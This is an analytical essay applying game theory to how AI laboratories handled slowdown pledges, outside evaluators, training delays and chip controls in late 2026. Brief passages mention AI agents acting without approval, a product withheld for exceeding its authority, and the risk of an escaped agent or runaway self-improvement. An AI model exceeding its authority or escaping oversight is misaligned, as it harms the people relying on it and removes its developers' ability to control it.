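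Meanwhile, Washington has kept trying to slow China down. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American restrictions on AI chips around the time of the summit. These are what a government seeking a lead would impose, which suggests that Washington ranks T, the payoff from racing alone, above R. But a government in a stag hunt might impose them too, as insurance, because a weaker rival could do less damage if the talks failed. Amodei, for example, wants both cooperation with China and strict chip controls. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

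### Did the evaluators arrive?

On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access an employee has, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators. Anthropic did this without waiting for OpenAI, which is evidence for the stag hunt.

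On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms are narrower than those Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and records. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from their reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

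In October OpenAI had also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they are right, the dismissals would discourage conversations with evaluators that a laboratory with nothing to hide should welcome. But a company in a stag hunt would still have trade secrets and punish staff who leaked them.

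Mowshowitz, who wants a stronger slowdown, is glad that OpenAI agreed to any of this when nobody forced it to. The record fits a company that wants to reassure the public and its rivals somewhat but does not want them to see everything. It could also fit a company in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has to match its competitor's openness to keep its reputation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, shows a difficulty with the reassurance itself. It examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of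 the increase.

Anthropic was therefore speeding up around the time its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. This doesn't prove he was insincere. Much of the increase came before his essay, and racing until others agree to stop is the better choice in both a prisoner's dilemma and a low-trust stag hunt. But a rival that read the report learned that Anthropic was moving faster than it had seemed from outside, so an honest inspection may have made a mutual slowdown less likely.

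Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A laboratory that fears helping its rivals in this way expects them to race if they can. That fear could be justified in either game, but it limits how much trust the evaluators can create.

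### A delay without an accident

Anthropic made its clearest attempt at restraint on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and make it behave as intended more reliably, and was moving more than 100 employees to such work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

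The delay doesn't fit a simple prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, because Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to delay anything. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic must have expected the delay to spare it more harm than losing ground would cause.

Anthropic might have had several other reasons for the new delay. According to its February policy, a company that thinks it has a significant lead is in a position to pause, and Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the new delay. That would make up some of the lost time. The delay could also help Anthropic's case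 for legislation that would slow its rivals.

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" suggests another reason. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. If restraint attracts talented staff and customers, a company that holds back alone loses less than it does in the models. That could move the company towards harmony even if its agents were no more dangerous. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

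Outsiders can't verify the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for the original date and will decide for itself when its security is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. Because of that earlier disclosure, the November essay revealed little new. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. Investors may have thought the delay cost little, though an index change that day also forced some funds to buy.

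### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days so that people can study a new model before it helps build its successor.

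The difference between the two periods suggests how much of Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. Suppose the first day of waiting spares a laboratory 99,000 dollars in expected harm, and each further day spares it 1,000 dollars less than the day before. If falling behind costs 86,000 dollars a day, a laboratory on its own stops waiting after 14 days. If all the laboratories wait together, none falls behind, and the only cost to each is getting its next model later. If that delay costs each laboratory 25,000 dollars a day, they would all prefer to wait 75 days.

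On the 30th day, waiting saves the laboratory 70,000 dollars. That isn't enough to make it wait alone, but all the laboratories would be better off if they waited together. Whether it would cheat on an agreement to wait depends on the value of a day's head start over rivals that are still waiting, which can't be inferred from the two periods. The game on that day is a prisoner's dilemma if the head start is worth more than 70,000 dollars and a stag hunt if it is worth less.

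Amodei wrote that legislation was the only way to ensure widespread compliance, which suggests that he expects some laboratories to cheat or refuse. That expectation fits a prisoner's dilemma, but also a stag hunt in which one laboratory out of five or six doesn't share the others' fears. He may also want a law because competition rules make it hard for companies to agree privately on a speed limit.

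Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded a few hours after Amodei's essay by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, treated the statement as an echo of Amodei's call. A delay to OpenAI's next model would have been stronger evidence that the laboratories were in a stag hunt and beginning to trust each other.

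### Did rivals use the pauses to gain ground?

Rivals did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei's first essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing or delaying its next training run. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

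The dates don't show that either company exploited a pause. OpenAI's September pause became public only after Opus 5.5 was out, and laboratories plan releases months ahead. Google could have learned of Anthropic's delay from the prospectus, but Google's first releases came before that. Both companies would probably have made the same releases if nobody had paused. Still, neither company visibly held back in response to a rival's restraint, which counts against a stag hunt with high trust.

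An 11-day pause was also too short to give rivals much of an advantage. If Anthropic's delay extends well beyond January, its rivals will have more time to decide whether to overtake it or follow its example.

### Do calls to slow down protect the leaders?

Critics attribute the laboratories' behaviour to commercial self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company calling for a slower race is the one winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay, and it raised 81.3 billion dollars in November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, alleges that the proposed regulation would depend on evaluators and safety groups with close ties to Anthropic. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that rules written around laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents "close the club" behind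 them.

A slowdown preserves the leader's lead, so R is much higher for the leader than for everybody else. The leader could then sincerely prefer mutual restraint even if it did not fear its own agents. Its followers might see a deadlock, since they would rather keep racing than accept second place.

The critics are right that Anthropic would benefit from some of these rules, but that doesn't show it proposed them for that reason. The proposed waiting period for models that advance the frontier counts against their explanation. It is hardest on whichever laboratory is ahead, because a follower whose models only match the best existing ones doesn't have to wait. If Congress defined the rule as Anthropic defines its own, it would help Anthropic's rivals catch up. Rules requiring expensive testing before every training run would help an incumbent more, and Amodei wants some of those too.

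The evaluators' independence matters for the same reason. Anthropic says they should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, but somebody has to pay them. If the laboratories do, a rival has less reason to trust a favourable report, and the checks will do less to turn an offer into an agreement.

### Training slowed down, but products did not

Almost all of this restraint concerned training. A laboratory that delays training its next model by six weeks can keep selling agents that act without approval, and the laboratories did. Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay. Google advertised its newest model as a coding agent. Anthropic's hold on new releases was meant to stop people from misusing its models, so it doesn't show that the company thinks agents should have less freedom.

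Two measures did limit what agents may do. OpenAI barred internet access for models in training, and Anthropic keeps a new model out of research on its successors for 14 days. Both apply inside the laboratory, where an escaped agent or a runaway cycle of self-improvement would greatly harm the laboratory itself. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only product a laboratory is known to have withheld for exceeding its authority.

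Amodei's five principles for legislation also would not require a person to approve each consequential step that a customer's agent takes. They cover risk assessment, testing, evaluators, the speed of self-improvement and the pace of the frontier, and they would let regulators block a dangerous release.

AI has become more autonomous inside the laboratories. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and AI is doing a growing share of the research that METR examined. The surveys of agents and of code review found that customers are also giving AI more autonomy.

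Restraint might differ between training and products because the payoffs differ. When a customer's agent makes a mistake, as one did at PocketOS, the customer usually bears most of the loss. The developer therefore loses little from ordinary agents' mistakes compared with the sales it would lose by offering only tools. This suggests a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock between laboratories over products, even if the same companies are in a stag hunt over training.
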